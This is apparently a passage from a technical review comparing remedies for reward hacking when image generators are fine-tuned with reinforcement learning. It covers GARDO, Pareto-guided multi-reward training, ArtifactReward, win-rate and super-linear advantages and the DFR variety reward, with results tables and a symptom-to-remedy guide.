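$$x_{t-\Delta t} = (1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0 + (t-\Delta t)\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\hat x_1 + \sin\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\,\epsilon\Big]$$

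Here $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$ are the model's estimates of the clean image and of the noise already present, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise, and $\eta$ sets the share of fresh noise. The squared sine and cosine sum to 1, so the total amount of noise is correct for any $\eta$.

The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and makes training faster. FLUX.1-dev's PickScore rose from 22.06 to 24.25, compared with 23.90 under Flow-GRPO. But Wang and Yu acknowledge that a higher score doesn't always mean a better image, and that their optimised images often contain too much detail. Using clean images stops leftover noise from affecting the score, but the scorer's own biases remain, and training can now exploit them more efficiently.

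### GARDO: restraining only suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every image, including those that the scorer rates correctly. GARDO, the method of He and colleagues, applies it only to images whose reward looks too high. For each image $x$, the program computes the share of the batch that it outscores on the training reward. It then subtracts the average of the same share on two other scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward:

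$$U(x) = w_{\text{reward}}(x) - \tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big]$$

Suppose an image outscores 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 30% on aesthetics and 40% on ImageReward. Its $U$ is $0.95 - 0.35 = 0.60$, a sign that the text reward may be misleading. The penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest $U$. That share grows by a tenth when average disagreement rises above its recent range, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below it.

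GARDO also replaces the penalty's reference model with the current generator whenever the measured distance passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at most. The penalty then limits how fast the generator changes, but not how far it can move from the base model in total.

To protect variety, the program multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with the image encoder DINOv3. This distance is usually well below 1, so multiplying by it shrinks most positive advantages, especially those of near-copies. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing from being unusual.

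These are the results after 2,000 steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a newer HPS model. The run with a penalty on every image also did not divide by each group's standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 15.6 |
| Penalty on every image, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.5 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 21.7 |
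| GARDO without the variety term | 0.95 | 22.1 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 25.0 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and lost far less quality. In the counting experiment, it matched the unpenalised run on one to nine objects and did better on ten, where it got 38% correct.

GARDO uses the aesthetic score and ImageReward to decide which images to restrain, so neither is fully held out. PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests, and both ended slightly below the base model's scores. The diversity figure has a similar problem because it is computed with DINOv3, the encoder GARDO uses to reward variety during training. The version trained without that reward avoids the problem, and its images were slightly less varied than the base model's.

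GARDO's main advantage over the ordinary penalty is speed. Flow-GRPO with a penalty also reached 0.95 without much loss of quality, but it needed more training, so a developer with time to spare may gain little from GARDO.

The extra scorers are small, and He and colleagues consider the added computation negligible. They say GARDO's main limitation is that it depends on these scorers. The gate can detect an error only if the other scorers rate the image lower. When Hong and colleagues tested clean and damaged images, the damaged image received the higher aesthetic score more often than the clean one did, so GARDO could easily fail to restrain training on an image with an extra limb.

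### Combining rewards

Another way to use several scorers is to train on all of them. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, hoping that each would correct the other's bias. The combination helped, especially on the larger Janus-Pro-7B. On the WISE benchmark, training on HPS alone lowered the overall score from 0.469 to 0.451, training on the detector alone left it unchanged, and training on both raised it to 0.516.

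Combining the two scorers only partly solved the problem. The mixture still favoured gains in HPS, so the colours stayed too strong. Neither scorer reliably detects bent objects or duplicated limbs, and if every scorer gives a damaged image the same score as a clean one, any weighted sum of their scores will too. T2I-R1, an existing recipe that combines four scorers, did no better than the pair on the larger model.

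Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that weighted sums also ignore that a simple prompt may allow a much higher score than a difficult one. They blame the usual training loss, a constant minus the weighted rewards, for setting one target for all prompts. The constant has no effect, because it disappears from the gradient. The problem is that the loss keeps pushing the score up even when an image is already as good as the prompt allows, and exploiting an error in the reward may then be the only way to raise it.

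Their method gives each prompt its own targets. Before training, the base model makes 50 images for the prompt and several scorers rate them. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier, the best available trade-offs between the scorers. Training then moves the scores of new images towards the frontier by minimising

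$$L = \sum_{m,j} \gamma_{mj}\,\lVert R(y_m) - R(x_j)\rVert^2$$

where $R$ is an image's list of scores, $x_j$ is a new image and $y_m$ is a frontier image. The weights $\gamma_{mj}$ match new images to frontier images at the lowest total cost, a calculation known as optimal transport. The loss shrinks as the new images approach their targets.

The method also drops unreliable scorers. At fixed intervals, GPT-4o checks the generated images for early signs of damage. Its judgments matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases. If there are any signs of damage, the program removes the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. Training then continues with the two strongest scorers, ICT and HP, which predicted human choices correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. In this last stage, the targets come from the best images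 of the current batch, so they can exceed the original frontier.

Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo and compared its images with the base model's on four scorers. The trained model's image won on all four for 17.1% of prompts and lost on all four for 2.4%. On the rest, the scorers disagreed or tied. A model trained on HP alone won on all four for 13.7% of prompts, slightly more often than any of the four weighted mixtures, so adding weak scorers to a strong one didn't help in this experiment.

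People preferred the method's images to the base model's in 76.3% of comparisons, and to those of the model trained on HP alone in 61.3%. The study used ten annotators and 300 prompts, but neither 300 nor 3,000 answers can give exactly 76.34%, the published figure. All the published win rates match a whole number of wins out of 93, so each probably comes from 93 results. That is enough to show a clear preference over the base model. The 61.3% has a confidence interval of about 51% to 71%, so the advantage over training on one good scorer could be small.

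Building the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each update took 3% longer. Ba and colleagues report that training then converged in a fifth of the time. However, their method back-propagates through the scorers, so it can't directly use object counts or edit distances. The frontier also reflects the scorers' mistakes, so if every scorer overrates one damaged image among the 50, that image becomes a target.

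### ArtifactReward: scoring what the other rewards miss

If no scorer in a mixture penalises deformities, developers can add one that does. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 generated images, some clean and some with artifacts. They improved the prompt for an existing vision-language judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining the model.

The first version of the question asked only whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program collected the cases where the judge's answers differed from the labels, and a language model suggested reasons for these mistakes and wrote new versions of the question. The program kept the versions for which the judge gave the correct answers the highest probability, then repeated the process. The final question directs the judge to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic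 styles.

The reward compares the probabilities that the judge gives to "yes" and "no":

$$R = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to five existing rewards. These are the overall WISE scores, which give 70% of the weight to consistency with the prompt, 20% to realism and 10% to aesthetics:

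| Original reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.3587 | 0.3799 | 0.4514 | 0.4881 |
| Detector | 0.3293 | 0.3821 | 0.4689 | 0.4935 |
| ORM | 0.3703 | 0.3964 | 0.4852 | 0.5121 |
| HPS and detector | 0.3787 | 0.4009 | 0.5161 | 0.5225 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.3916 | 0.4040 | 0.5157 | 0.5352 |

The score rose in every case. For the small model trained with HPS, nearly all of the gain came from realism, which rose from 0.4515 to 0.5760. Consistency hardly changed, and the aesthetic score fell from 0.6115 to 0.5470. Part of that fall may be welcome, because HPS had made the colours too strong, but people who like vivid images might see it as a loss. When the detector was the original reward, the small model's aesthetic score rose from 0.4395 to 0.5065.

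The remedy needs a modest set of labelled images and one additional judgement per training image from a seven-billion-parameter model. ArtifactReward scored the damaged image higher in 39 of 202 test pairs, and the generator can learn to exploit those errors, as it can with any scorer. As the generator improves, its remaining artifacts may look different from those used to develop the question, so developers would need to label new images periodically. GPT-4o assigned the WISE grades, so people would still need to confirm that they also find the images more realistic.

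### Win rates and super-linear advantages

The next group of remedies keeps the scorer but changes how much each score influences training. The simplest is to skip GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so that near-ties no longer get as much weight as large differences. He and colleagues tried this without a KL penalty. After training on GenEval, the HPSv3 score was 6.91 instead of 6.73, so the change recovered only about 6% of what training had lost. After training on text recognition, it recovered about 13%.

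These results suggest that the division is not the main cause of the damage, at least for these two rewards. The change might help more with a preference model, where near-ties are probably more common, because object counts and edit distances change in fairly large jumps.

Pref-GRPO, by Wang and colleagues, replaces separate ratings with comparisons. A judge picks the better image in each pair within a group, and an image's reward is its share of wins.

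The argument for comparisons is that a judge can often pick the better of two similar images even when its separate grades for them don't differ meaningfully. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 5.84 points on UniGenBench, which Gemini 2.5 Pro grades. They report larger gains on text (12.69 points) and logical reasoning (12.04 points), with no loss of perceptual quality.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of eight images needs 28, and Flow-GRPO's usual group of 24 needs 276, whereas scoring those 24 images separately takes only 24 ratings. The method also needs a judge that can compare images, so it doesn't suit a reward that counts objects. If the judge tends to pick the darker of two otherwise equal images, the win rates will reward darker images during training.

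Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, assume that large score differences are more trustworthy than small ones, and increase the contrast between them. If $\Delta r$ is an image's score minus the group's mean, its new advantage is

$$\tilde A = \text{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a difference ten times as large gets a hundred times the weight. The program then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, so a prompt whose images get nearly equal scores has little effect on the update.

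The formula follows from changing how much training charges for each change in the generator. For an image $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$ and advantage $A(y)$, training chooses the change $\delta\pi(y)$ that maximises

$$\int A\,\delta\pi\,dy - \frac{1}{2\eta}\int \frac{(\delta\pi)^2}{|A|^\gamma\,\pi_0}\,dy$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. The second term charges less for changes to images with large advantages. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\delta\pi = \eta\,\pi_0\,|A|^\gamma A$, which is the formula above. The derivation doesn't show that large differences are trustworthy. That remains an assumption about the scorer.

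Sun and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, with DanceGRPO as the comparison:

| Test | Base model | DanceGRPO | Super-linear shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Requested style, short prompts | 86.2 | 76.3 | 82.3 |
| Text, short prompts | 37.6 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
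| UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

The new method avoided most of the damage that DanceGRPO caused and learned the training rewards faster. It still left the model worse than its base at counting, style, text and long prompts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many short prompts, which could explain the decline on long ones. The experiment changed both the shape and the scaling of the advantages, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

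The assumption fails when a scorer makes a large mistake. Suppose a detector passes 23 of 24 correct images and wrongly fails the other. Before shaping, the failed image's advantage is 23 times as large as that of each other image, with the opposite sign. With $\gamma = 1$, it becomes 529 times as large. Super-linear shaping therefore seems better suited to preference models with many small, noisy differences than to pass-or-fail checks. Win rates instead limit the influence of extreme scores, so the choice between the two methods should depend on which kind of error the scorer makes.

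### DFR: a reward for variety

Neither win rates nor super-linear shaping rewards variety. The KL penalty does protect some variety, but indirectly, since it compares the two models' denoising steps and not their finished images. DFR (Distributional Functional Rewards), the training method of Passaro and colleagues, adds a reward that depends on the whole set of images. In general form, it maximises

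$$\mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(p)$$

where $\mathcal{R}(p)$ is a penalty on the generator's distribution of images, $p$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Training needs a separate number for each image, so the method asks how much the penalty would change if images like $x$ became slightly more common. The negative of that change is the image's extra reward, $r_{\mathcal{R}}(x)$. The program adds it to the advantage, after subtracting the group's average:

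$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \lambda\big(r_{\mathcal{R}}(x_i) - \text{mean}_j\, r_{\mathcal{R}}(x_j)\big)$$

To encourage variety, the extra reward is the negative of an image's average DreamSim similarity to the others in its group. Suppose three of four images are identical and the fourth has a similarity of 0 to them. Each of the three has an average similarity of 2/3 to the other images, and the fourth has 0. Subtracting the group's mean extra reward leaves each of the three with about −0.17 and the fourth with +0.5. If all four images are equally correct, training favours the fourth.

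If the unusual image is the only wrong one, the task reward counteracts the bonus. With pass-or-fail scores, the wrong image has an advantage of −1.73 before the bonus, and the others have +0.58. In this example, the wrong image would end up with a higher advantage than the others only if $\lambda$ were above about 3.5. GARDO avoids this risk by leaving negative advantages unchanged, whereas DFR depends on a sensible choice of $\lambda$.

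Another version uses maximum mean discrepancy. It rewards an image for being far from the trained model's other images and close to the base model's images for the same prompt, so it discourages drift as well as repetition. A third version uses the Fréchet distance. All three also keep an ordinary KL-style penalty for stability.

Passaro and colleagues compared DFR with RAM, the fast training method it builds on, when RAM used ordinary KL penalties. At matched reward, DFR increased variety by up to 29% and reduced drift by up to 12%. In one GenEval comparison, the DFR version based on maximum mean discrepancy scored 0.95 with 9% more variety, but took 7% longer to train. In a comparison on text, the DreamSim version scored 0.96 with 17% more variety and took 1% longer.

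These improvements are relative to another trained model, and the base model is still more varied. A 29% gain would raise a DreamSim diversity of 0.16, typical of the weakly penalised GenEval runs, to only about 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the base model. DFR also trained 36 to 41 times faster than Flow-GRPO, but that speed comes from RAM. The new term doesn't correct the scorer's errors, so a generator could produce more varied images that all have the same kind of fault.

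### Matching a remedy to a symptom

Apart from the human comparisons by Ba and colleagues, almost all of these results come from other automated scores, some of which are also used in the training they are meant to check. A remedy that improves several such scores may have moved the damage to something none of them measures. Before adopting a remedy, a developer should have people compare its images with those of both the base model and the model trained without it.

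The table lists a suggested first remedy for each symptom, based on the mechanisms and experiments described so far. Nobody has tested the table as a whole.

| Symptom | First remedy to try | Main cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out quality falls while the GenEval or text score stays high | Restart with a KL penalty, and keep a stopping rule | Longer training; tuning $\beta$ | Hacking on some prompts; loss of variety |
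| The KL penalty makes training too slow | GARDO's selective penalty and changing reference | Two extra scorers | Faults that all the scorers overrate; gradual drift from the base model |
| Colours become garish under a preference model | Replace it with a scorer that agrees better with people, or remove it from the mixture | Human labels to compare scorers | Biases in the new scorer |
| Backgrounds become bare under a detector reward | Penalise surplus objects only in counting prompts, and add a quality score | Choosing weights; possibly slower learning | Layouts that suit the detector |
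| Limbs multiply or objects bend | Add an artifact reward | About 200 labelled images; another judgement per image | Artifacts that the judge misses; lower aesthetic scores |
| Letters are malformed but the text score is high | Use a text reader trained to mark malformed letters | A large labelled training set | Damage outside the lettering |
| Images darken or change style although scores within a group are close | Use win rates, preferably from a judge that compares pairs | 276 comparisons for 24 images | Biases in the judge's comparisons |
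| Small, noisy score differences drive training | Scale advantages by batch, or use super-linear shaping | Tuning $\gamma$ | Greater harm from rare, large errors |
| One scorer's gains come at the expense of others | Set separate targets for each prompt | About 12% of training time for the frontiers; scorers must vary smoothly | Damaged images that become targets |
| Different seeds give nearly the same image | Add a DFR variety term | 1% to 7% more training time in two tests; tuning $\lambda$ | Less variety than the base model; varied but faulty images |
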